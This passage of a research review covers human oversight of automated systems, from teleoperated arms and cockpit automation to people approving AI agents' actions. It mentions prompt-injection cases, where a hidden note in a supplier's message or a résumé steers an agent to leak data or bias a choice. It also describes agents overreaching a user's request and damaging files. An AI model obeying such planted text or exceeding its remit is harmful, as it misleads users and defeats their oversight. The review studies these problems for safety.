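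The evidence is limited because the experiment used only two people and a simple simulated block. The routines were also crude. They stopped all motion before each step, and the heavy block could drift a long way before it came to rest. At first the subjects treated the job as automated and thought they only had to press switches, although they still had to judge distances and durations before starting a routine. This observation is probably more general than the timings. McCandlish saw some evidence in the error scores that people were more careless with the routines, but the difference in errors was not statistically significant.

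McCandlish's program delayed signals from the stop switch by the same amount as those from the hand controls, so an order to stop a routine reached the gripper 12.8 seconds late. This weakness matters for any veto. In the terms used for agents, the reaction time was at least 12.8 seconds, even if the operator saw the trouble at once. During that time, the protection against a bad move came from the routine itself, which stopped lowering the block when it detected the ground.

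At the end of the 1970s, another MIT engineer, Thurston Brooks, ran a larger test with a system called SUPERMAN. Operators used it for jobs such as fetching a tool from a rack, removing a nut and opening a valve. Brooks compared supervisory control with four kinds of manual control under simulated conditions. Under supervisory control, the computer did the predictable parts of each job and left the unpredictable ones to the person. This worked better than the weaker kinds of manual control, such as steering the arm with switches or a joystick, even without a transmission delay.

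### Reflexes

Brooks's result bears on a common account of supervisory control as a remedy for signal delay, designed for a person overseeing a slower machine. Sheridan's survey gives a second motive. According to Sheridan, work he and Ferrell published in 1967 showed that supervisory control had advantages even without signal delay, because a remote arm that is about to collide with something or is losing its grip has to react faster than a distant operator can. For example, a touch sensor wired to a small computer can close the arm's jaws in time to stop a glass from slipping, while an operator watching on a television screen will close them too late even if the picture is live.

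The theory therefore allowed for fast machine action from the start, just as it allowed for automatic safeguards in a nuclear plant. The supervisor controlled the machine by choosing the task and its limits beforehand, and the machine could act quickly within those limits. The theory's designers did not expect the supervisor to veto the machine's grip as it tightened.

That arrangement gives some support to people who let software agents act at full speed, but the limits in these experiments were unusually tight. Each of McCandlish's routines did one thing, ended by itself, could affect only the block, and used a sensor to check whether the step had worked. Reacting fast also prevented losses, because the jaws could close on an object as it slipped. When an agent deletes records in a fraction of a second, the speed is only a convenience. The remote-arm work supports fast action where a person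 has already fixed what the action can touch and the machine can sense its own mistakes. It does not support the broader claim that a supervisor need not keep up.

### Drawing the arm before its picture arrives

Some remote work is too irregular for routines, so the operator has to steer. A predictive display shortens the operator's waiting by using a computer model to immediately draw where the remote machine will be, before the real picture arrives.

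Sheridan's survey describes a display that predicts how a remote arm will move. When the operator moves the control, the command goes to the real arm and, at the same time, to a computer model of the arm beside the operator. The computer calculates how each joint will move and draws the result as a stick figure over the delayed television picture. With a round trip of three seconds, the stick figure moves immediately, the real arm starts to move about a second and a half later, and the operator sees it start to move at three seconds. If the model is right, the arm in the picture then moves to where the stick figure already is.

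The operator can steer by the stick figure as though there were no delay. She sees when the drawn jaws reach the block, and can begin the next movement while the last is still in transit. She still has to stop occasionally and wait for the real picture, but she can move for longer between stops. Sheridan says this saves several cycles of moving and waiting.

The move-and-wait formula can be used to estimate how much time a predictive display would save. In McCandlish's task with an 8-second delay, people took 180 seconds, including about 94 seconds spent on nearly 12 waits. If the display let them skip half of the waits, they would finish in about 133 seconds, a saving of roughly a quarter. It would save nothing if there were no delay, and it could never remove all the waits, because a careful operator would still want to see the real block in the hole before opening the jaws.

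William Verplank, who had worked with Sheridan on the scale of ten levels, applied prediction to a submersible without a cable. Such a vehicle sends still images by sound, which carries so little information that each image is old before the next arrives. His display marked the vehicle's present position, computed from the pilot's commands, on the last image. A submersible's position is harder to predict than that of an arm bolted to a base. The arm goes almost exactly where its motors put it, but a submersible coasts and drifts in currents, so the error in its computed position grows until the next image corrects it.

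By the time of Sheridan's survey, he and a student named Noyes had demonstrated the stick figure for an arm, in work dated 1984, but nobody had demonstrated it for an arm mounted on a moving vehicle. The motions of the arm and the vehicle affect each other, and the computers of the time had trouble drawing even one of them in full detail as fast as the operator's hand moved.

In 1990 Antal Bejczy, Won Kim and Steven Venema of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory replaced the stick figure with a detailed drawing of the whole arm, which they called a phantom robot. They calibrated the drawing to line up with the arm in the camera picture, then let operators drive the phantom against the still image of the task. In a preliminary experiment in which operators only tapped targets, the display improved performance significantly when the delay was long. The improvement came during free motion, before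 the arm touched anything. The researchers also concluded that three-dimensional work in general would need two camera views or a stereoscopic one. With a single camera, Black's students had lowered the peg believing it was over the hole when it was in front of the hole or behind it.

### Running ahead of the arm

With an ordinary predictive display, the real arm repeats the drawing's movements at the same speed, a few seconds later. Lynn Conway, Richard Volz and Michael Walker, also in 1990, proposed controls that let the operator move the drawing without the arm having to match its motion or speed.

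One control, the time clutch, lets the drawn arm run ahead of the real one by more than the signal delay. An arm in space may move slowly for safety, so an operator could trace a path in 10 seconds that the real arm needs 40 seconds to follow. The computer stores the path for the arm to follow, which gives the operator 30 seconds to plan the next stretch or to slow down for a delicate part. A second control, the position clutch, lets her move the drawn arm without adding to the path. She can try an approach, find that the jaws meet the block at a bad angle, and move to a better starting point before she engages the clutch again. A third control, the time brake, runs the drawn arm backwards along its path and cancels the movements that the real arm has not yet made.

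By storing a path ahead of the arm, the operator gives herself a veto window, in which she can take back a movement after drawing it but before the arm makes it. The brake cannot recall a command already on its way to the arm, so she cannot cancel a movement in the last second or two before it happens. Conway and colleagues reported that the clutches improved performance substantially, including when there was no delay.

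Sheridan describes a stricter version, in which the commands go only to the simulation at first. The operator adjusts and repeats a manoeuvre until she is satisfied with the outcome, and only then sends the commands to the real machine, much as a user might preview an agent's changes before they are made. Sheridan saw this kind of rehearsal as a way to avoid wasting scarce resources in space. He also wanted the simulator to track the real machine continuously, so that each rehearsal would start from the machine's actual position.

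Janez Funda, Thomas Lindsay and Richard Paul at the University of Pennsylvania combined the simulation with supervisory control and called the method teleprogramming. The operator works in a simulated copy of the remote site. When the simulated arm touches something, the computer immediately calculates the force and applies it to the operator's hand. Because the force never crosses the link, this avoids the instability that delayed force causes. The program turns the operator's actions into short instructions, such as moving in one direction until contact, which the real robot later carries out in order. If a movement does not end as specified, the robot stops and reports, and the operator resumes from a corrected model.

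### How prediction fails

A predictive display is only as accurate as its model, and the operator cannot tell whether a prediction is right until the real picture arrives. In the precise version of Black's peg task, the hole was an eighth of an inch wider than the peg, which leaves about 1.6 millimetres on each side. If someone has nudged the camera and the computer draws the jaws 2 millimetres from their true position, the drawing shows the peg going into the hole, but the real peg lands on the rim.

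Contact is harder to predict than free movement. A model of an arm in empty space needs only the lengths and angles of its parts, while a model of a peg sliding into a hole also needs the friction and stiffness of both and the exact direction of the push. Small errors in these values can make the model wrong about whether the peg slides or jams. A drawing that left out the table would have shown the jaws that Black's students pressed into it as free to move. The gain from a display is probably smaller than a count of waits suggests, because the delay matters most in the final alignment, where contact begins and the prediction is least reliable.

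The scene can change too. The model is only as current as the last picture or survey, so it still shows the block upright after the real block has fallen over. A predictive display shows the results of the operator's commands but cannot show events with other causes. Move-and-wait protects against this because each movement starts from a new picture, and each wait that the display removes is one fewer chance for the operator to notice a change.

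The risk grows with the operator's lead. An operator who has used the time clutch to get 30 seconds ahead has drawn 30 seconds of movements, assuming the earlier ones worked. If the first movement knocks the block over, the picture of it reaches her after the signal delay, when the arm is already carrying out the next ones. She can cancel the rest of the queue with the time brake, but only if she is watching the delayed picture and not the drawing. The Pennsylvania robot compared each result with the expected one and stopped by itself when they differed, so the operator did not have to notice the error.

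## Consent and exception under time pressure in cockpits and weapon systems

Moving and waiting works only if the machine can stop safely while its operator thinks. An airliner in flight cannot stop, and a missile battery that waits too long may not survive. Two aircraft approaching head-on, each at 250 metres per second, close a 10-kilometre gap in 20 seconds. A ballistic missile falling at 1,500 metres per second covers 15 kilometres in 10 seconds. Once computers took over much of the flying and target tracking, pilots and air-defence crews became the first supervisors who regularly had to make their most serious decisions in seconds.

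Airliner designers first used automation to warn pilots and left the response to them. A ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm when the aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, and a collision-avoidance system issues instructions to climb or descend. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) notes that neither system flies the manoeuvre. The collision-avoidance system is designed for a pilot who starts to respond within about five seconds. Pilots can do so because they rehearse the response and have very few manoeuvres to choose from. According to Billings, crashes in which crews flew an aircraft under control into the ground fell sharply after airliners began to carry ground proximity warning systems in 1975.

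### Billings's case for consent

Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. To command, they must take part, and to take part, they must know what the automation is doing and what it will do next. In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls Billings applying the same reasoning to air traffic control, saying that it is unfair to hold controllers responsible for something over which they lack full authority.

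Management by consent fits these principles because the pilot must do something before the machine acts, and so has at least one chance to find out what it is about to do. Under management by exception, a busy pilot may first learn of the machine's plan when the aircraft moves. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) gives another reason to keep people involved, which is that no designer can foresee every situation in a complex environment.

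Billings also drew on accidents. Airlines installed altitude alerts and take-off configuration warnings as a backup in case a crew missed a checklist step. The warnings worked dependably for years, and crews came to treat them as the main alert. In take-off accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration, and the warning that should have caught the omission did not sound. Billings suggests that having a usually reliable warning may have changed how the crews behaved. Management by exception generally has this weakness, because a supervisor who relies on alarms takes silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

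But accident rates in American air transport had stayed level or fallen during ten years of highly automated aircraft with two-person crews, and Billings did not claim that automation had made flying more dangerous. His case for keeping the pilot in command therefore rests on principle and on a particular class of accident. It also depends on pilots understanding what they consent to.

### Consent without understanding

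Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter surveyed 206 airline pilots for *Automation management strategies* (1998). The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, mostly because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, their workload was high or the task was not critical. They were therefore more willing to give up the requirement for consent when they were busy and had the least attention to spare for watching the machine. Automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point, and many thought that overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both.

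Consent can fail as a safeguard even when operators prefer it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control instructions (clearances). Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse or correct what the automation proposed. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed.

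Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict the instruction itself is wrong, as when a controller clears a crew to descend to an altitude above their current one. In an implementation conflict the instruction is sound, but the automation does more than the pilot expects, does less, or carries it out in an unwanted way. The 757 pilots were particularly bad at catching implementation conflicts, especially when the automation did more than they expected.

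The flight computers of the time did this in ordinary use. In some of them, changing the landing runway also deleted every altitude restriction stored for the descent. That makes sense if the new runway means landing in the opposite direction. If the pilot is only moving to a parallel runway, the restrictions still apply, and pilots often didn't notice that they were gone. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that pilots of automated aircraft no longer scan all their instruments and check only the ones they expect to change, so an unexpected extra action happens where they aren't looking. Even when they opened the right page in one simulator study, nearly a quarter of the pilots missed the error on it, because the screen was cluttered with similar numbers.

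Reducing the pilot's workload could make the problem worse. In a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes, a system loaded clearances from air traffic control straight into the flight computer. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice the impossible "descent" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some of them began troubleshooting an autopilot that was working correctly.

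Trust also affected detection. Olson's (1999) doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots detected fewer conflicts if they trusted air traffic control highly or had little trust in the automation. The thesis, the conference paper and the 2001 article examine nearly the same factors and probably overlap in their data, so they count as one line of evidence. That evidence is still unusually relevant because the participants were professional pilots who flew this type of aircraft.

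An accident in 1995 shows how long an experienced crew can take to notice a problem. A Boeing 757 was nearing Cali, Colombia, when its crew accepted an unplanned straight-in approach that left them short of time. They entered "R" in the flight computer, intending to fly to a point called Rozo, but in its database "R" stood for a beacon near Bogotá, roughly in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost all the way round while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to realise it was going the wrong way. It then hit a mountain. The computer had done what the crew entered, so requiring their consent could have helped only if the computer had also shown them where the entry would take the aircraft.

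### Events that nobody announces

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied a related failure, the omission error, in which people miss a problem because they rely on an automated aid that doesn't announce it. In an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported landmarks as they passed them on a map, and watched four gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

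| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, out of 88 routine events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct, out of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved students' performance on average but made it much worse in the cases where the aid failed. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3%. If those events had been the dangerous ones, the unaided group would have been far safer. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds before it reset, but the low miss rate without the aid shows that this was enough time to respond. The aided students missed more events because they had stopped watching closely.

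The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students who gave higher estimates of the number of wrong instructions made fewer errors.

Skitka then tested four remedies with another 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs: a second crew member, training that stressed the need to verify the aid's messages, the word "Verify" on every message, and training about the bias itself. None reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Training about the bias did reduce the number of wrong instructions that people followed, from 3.84 to 2.59. The omission result suggests that warning labels may not prevent missed events, although students working for course credit may care less than people with something at stake.

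Professional airline pilots did no better in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation bias*. They missed about 55% of the events that the automation failed to bring to their attention. Making some of them formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That comparison was made after the fact, so it may only reflect a tendency of careful pilots to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, so pilots' own accounts of what they checked are unreliable.

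### Who decides when time runs out

Inagaki analysed whether the pilot or the computer should decide whether to abort a take-off after an engine failure, when the pilot has a second or two to respond. He concluded that neither should always have the final say. If the engine fails well below the speed at which the aircraft can no longer stop on the runway, the pilot should decide. If it fails so close to that speed that a hesitating pilot would decide too late, the computer should decide.

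A simplified version of the argument uses the earlier formula for a veto. Let $q_h$ be the chance that the person decides correctly when she has time, and $q_m$ the chance that the machine decides correctly. If deciding too late is as bad as deciding wrongly, the machine should decide whenever

$$q_m > P(T < W) \times q_h$$

A pilot who is right 99% of the time should give way to a computer that is right 95% of the time once her chance of finishing in time, $P(T < W)$, falls below 96%. So a machine with worse judgement can be the better choice, but only when the time window is short. If the window can be as long as the person needs, $P(T < W)$ is close to 1 and the person should decide.

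Inagaki, Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh added a level for emergencies, numbered 6.5, to the scale of automation. At this level, the computer tells the person what it is about to do, to prevent surprise, and then does it without giving her a chance to object. A level-six system that allows half a second for a veto is effectively the same, and calling it 6.5 would avoid implying that she can stop it.

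Few studies directly compare consent and exception. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had twelve people each supervise one, two or four simulated drones by hand, by consent and by exception, with a decision aid that was right either always or 95% of the time. Performance was clearly better with consent than with either alternative. But the sample was small, and four drones is a light load compared with the queues of requests that a fleet of agents can produce.

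In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles at once. The participants redirected missiles in flight to urgent targets, with a computer helping them replan. With 16 missiles, their performance fell on three measures, and so did their awareness of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance starts to fall seriously once an operator is busy about 70% of the time, so a reviewer would reach capacity well before being busy all the time.

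Even a supervisor with spare capacity has to choose when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a future system in which aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would manage only the exceptions. If the controllers stepped in early, they had little evidence that anything was wrong and disrupted flights whose problems might have resolved without them. If they waited for clear evidence, they had little time left to solve the problem. A longer veto window eases this dilemma only if evidence of a fault appears early in it.

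### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system defends against aircraft and missiles. Its software tracks objects on radar, classifies them and works out how to engage them. In automatic mode it also launches interceptors unless an operator overrides it in the few seconds available. The mode exists because a salvo of ballistic missiles could arrive faster than a crew could approve each launch.

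During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly forces. The operators had about a minute to decide, and they launched. According to the ministry's inquiry, they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry judged that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

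A minute is longer than the window in most of the experiments above. The extra time didn't help because the screen wrongly showed a missile coming straight at the crew, and any delay seemed to put their own lives at risk. The false information increased the time pressure, which in turn made the error harder to catch.

Ten days later another Patriot unit destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the officer in charge had ordered the crew to ready the launchers but gave no order to fire. The officer probably thought he could still decide whether to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

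Friendly flights also far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made the crews' job harder. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. Operators who had trained on simulated attacks, where most alarms are real, would have had little reason to expect that. The board recommended giving operators more control.

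Doctrine matters as well as software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contrasts Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's comparable system for ships. The Army tended to trust the machine, while the Navy relied more on the crew's judgement.

### Acting only when the pilot cannot

The US Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. It works like Inagaki's example of level six, but with a much later deadline. The computer continually calculates the path of one recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. The computer takes over only when waiting longer would mean hitting the ground. The pilot can override it.

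The system is designed to act late because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept taking the controls. Its engineers ranked avoiding harm first and not getting in the pilot's way second, both ahead of preventing collisions. By the time the system acts, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it nearly always takes over from someone who is unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. In 2016 a student pilot in Arizona blacked out in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived towards the desert faster than sound. His instructor shouted at him to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

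Both Patriot and the F-16 system act within seconds and leave people little chance to veto them. Patriot's mistakes can be more serious, because an unnecessary launch can kill a crew, while an unnecessary pull-up loses some height and speed. Patriot also has to infer what an unknown object is from the way it flies, whereas the F-16's computer uses the aircraft's position and speed and a map of fixed terrain.

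### What carries over to office software

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the idea of a human in the loop partly to aviation, where the person prevents accidental harm, and partly to debates over autonomous weapons, where the person authorises a grave act. They note that the user of an AI agent does both jobs while trying to get her own work done.

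The finding about extra actions probably applies best to software agents. A pilot who approves a runway change without noticing that it removes her altitude restrictions is in much the same position as a user who approves a script to remove inactive customers without noticing that it also deletes their invoices. Both check for the effect they asked for. The omission errors are likely to carry over too, because both students and airline pilots made them, and an agent's report that all went well is like an aid that gives no warning.

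Aviation's successes are harder to copy. Airline pilots train for years and return to the simulator regularly, and they respond to a collision warning with one of a few rehearsed movements. A user of an office agent may have had no training in supervising it, and may be asked to approve almost any command a computer can run. Engineers can also calculate how many seconds an aircraft has before it reaches the ground, but nobody can calculate in the same way how long a user has before a wrong deletion does lasting harm, because that depends on backups and on who needs the records next.

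The user has more time to decide than the pilot, since a deletion or a payment can usually wait. That advantage shrinks when an agent is, for example, blocking an attack on a server, because each minute of waiting adds to the damage.

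## Experiments on people who approve an agent's actions

In the largest experiment on approval prompts, people caught about one in seven dangerous actions. An approval prompt lets the user take as long as she wants, which a missile crew rarely can, so the result suggests that lack of time is not the main reason human vetoes fail.

When a person approves a dangerous action, common explanations are that she may have had too little time to judge it, may have answered so many prompts that she no longer reads them, or may have seen a command without being shown what it would do. These problems need different remedies, because more time doesn't help someone who has stopped reading, and fewer prompts don't help if they still don't show what will happen.

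### One dangerous command per session

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor to do coding work with Claude Code, its coding agent, in an environment created solely for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

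The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, a program that allows or blocks each tool call in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check allowed 116 commands, and adding the testers would have stopped only 6 of them. At their overall rate, the testers would have stopped about 16. Those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too, so a person and a program are not independent safeguards.

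Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't have harmed them. A developer with her own production database at risk would probably catch more than 13.6%. The experimenters chose the commands, and the company had designed the check to stop destructive and irreversible actions, which most people would call clearly dangerous. The check might do worse on subtler ones. The company also didn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

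These limits are unlikely to reverse a result of 800 to 6, but they make the 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers catch a dangerous command in their own work. The test was realistic in one respect, since only one command in each session was dangerous and the testers had no reason to expect it.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Some of that drop may reflect who the testers were, since those who got through 50 prompts before the dangerous one appeared may have been quicker to click from the start. Even if longer sessions caused the whole drop, it would explain few of the misses. If testers had blocked 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and the extra 36 are 4% of the 910 they approved.

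### Deciding in advance

A user can also make some of these decisions before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for what the participant had asked. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they fell outside the request.

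One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model reviewed the actions beforehand, let eight of the necessary ones run, and passed the other ten actions to the participant, including all the overreach. Each person in the third group wrote rules for four categories of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), choosing whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or must never do it. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran without a prompt.

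| | Approving every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total intervention time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Average time per prompt | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 9.0 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules didn't reliably save time either. Writing them took about half a minute, which offset most of the time saved by the shorter list of prompts.

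The rules failed mainly because most of them put off the decision. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide later. They then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw, or 67%, while the other groups approved 40% and 46%. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under a permissive rule. Yan could not explain why people with rules approved more. Some of the group were also recruited later, and not at random. The rules did at least as badly in the original random sample, but only 16 people in that sample had written any.

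These rules also need a program to sort tools into categories. Yan built one with a language model and tested it separately. When a rule banned a category, the program still allowed 14% of the tools in that category.

The people asked to approve every action had no deadline and saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in ordinary words, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". They still approved 40% of the overreach, and none of the three explanations accounts for that. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task did not require it, so an approval was not always a mistake. Some people may have wanted the lounge pass, and 30 of the 34 approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would consider good service. Twelve let the agent read their private messages.

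Some approvals went against what people had said they wanted. In a questionnaire before the task, people in the rules group had answered "never" to examples of certain actions. When 56 such actions later came up as prompts, they approved 24.

### Does more time help?

In the experiments with prompts, people decided how long to look, and they didn't look for long. Yan's participants averaged 8 to 12 seconds per prompt, even less than the 16-second median in Hossain and colleagues' study. People who looked for longer would presumably catch more.

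Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people use a coding agent for six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic tests caught in two, and had a silent defect that the tests missed in two. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which fits with people stopping to read and think.

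The difference in minutes overstates the value of looking longer, because participants who found the defect also had to spend time getting it fixed. The confidence ratings are more informative. Participants could take as long as they wanted, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so they didn't think they needed more time.

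*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the steps of an agent that operates a computer. A new display cut the time they took to find errors and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

None of these experiments gave people a countdown, so they provide little evidence of how a short veto window affects someone supervising an agent. The closest evidence is still the simulator study by Olson and Sarter, in which airline pilots missed more conflicts when they were under time pressure.

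### Tired, or used to safe prompts

Seeing many prompts could cause misses by tiring the reviewer, as in Turan's model, or by teaching her that prompts are nearly always safe. A break would relieve her fatigue but would not change what she had learned.

Either fatigue or learning could explain the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, but evidence from code review points more towards learning. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The typical reviewer wrote only 17 reviews over several months, too few to tire anyone. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and comments on individual lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the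 same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

This was not an experiment, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved, approving more of their work would have been sensible. The reviewers may also have been busier, since their median time to respond rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The fall in comments makes it plausible that habit played a part, but doesn't prove it.

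Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint that reviewers become less alert as soon as something goes right. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the tests had failed, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came between the two, they resolved it in 1 of 11, though only six people contributed to that second figure.

In Yan's experiment, automated review cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 and raised the share involving overreach from 39% to 70%, but participants blocked no more of the overreach. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Zhou and colleagues found that people don't object to being asked as such, since 81% of their participants preferred checks during a task to a single check at the end.

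The most serious effect of too many prompts is that some users turn them off and then don't see dangerous actions before they run. Experiments can miss this effect because their participants usually can't turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 user reports of agents damaging files. The user's review played a part in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the agent's actions had run under automatic approval. Some users had chosen that setting to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

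### What the prompt leaves out

In 31 of the same reports, the problem was a prompt that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. Short commands can be just as uninformative as long ones that are hard to read. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code setup.py contains to run.

Hossain and colleagues tested this explanation most directly. In one of their scenarios, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is correct and the file has an ordinary name. The request is forbidden only because of the data the agent copied into the file several steps earlier.

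Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests on one of four screens. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Comprehension questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% |
| The user's instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% |
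| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. People also took longer to read the fuller screens, so the first three rows can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the extra time. The last two rows avoid this problem because their screens contain identical facts, and people with the last screen approved fewer unsafe requests in less time. But the adjusted difference between those two was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it could be chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

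Arranging facts for people can only help if the facts are true. Hossain and colleagues took theirs from a separate program that recorded what the agent did. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 303 participants had to rely on an agent that an attacker had already compromised. They did realistic tasks, such as picking the best job candidate with the help of an assistant that had been steered by a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong. In some scenarios technical experts did worse than others, apparently because they trusted the agent's procedure and paid less attention to the content. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to verify.

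Supervision can help when the danger is visible. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight tasks alone on manipulative websites and eight while overseeing Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Hossain and colleagues, who cite the study, report that overseeing the agent helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

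Developers have long reviewed code changes using diffs, which show exactly what lines each change adds and removes. A prompt to approve a command usually offers no equivalent, so the same person may check an agent's code closely but barely check its actions.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*) surveyed 203 developers about how they review their agents' code and approve their agents' actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or outside services.

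Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types without looking closely. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which would fit the results of Hossain and colleagues. The explanation may instead be that careful people read both diffs and prompts.

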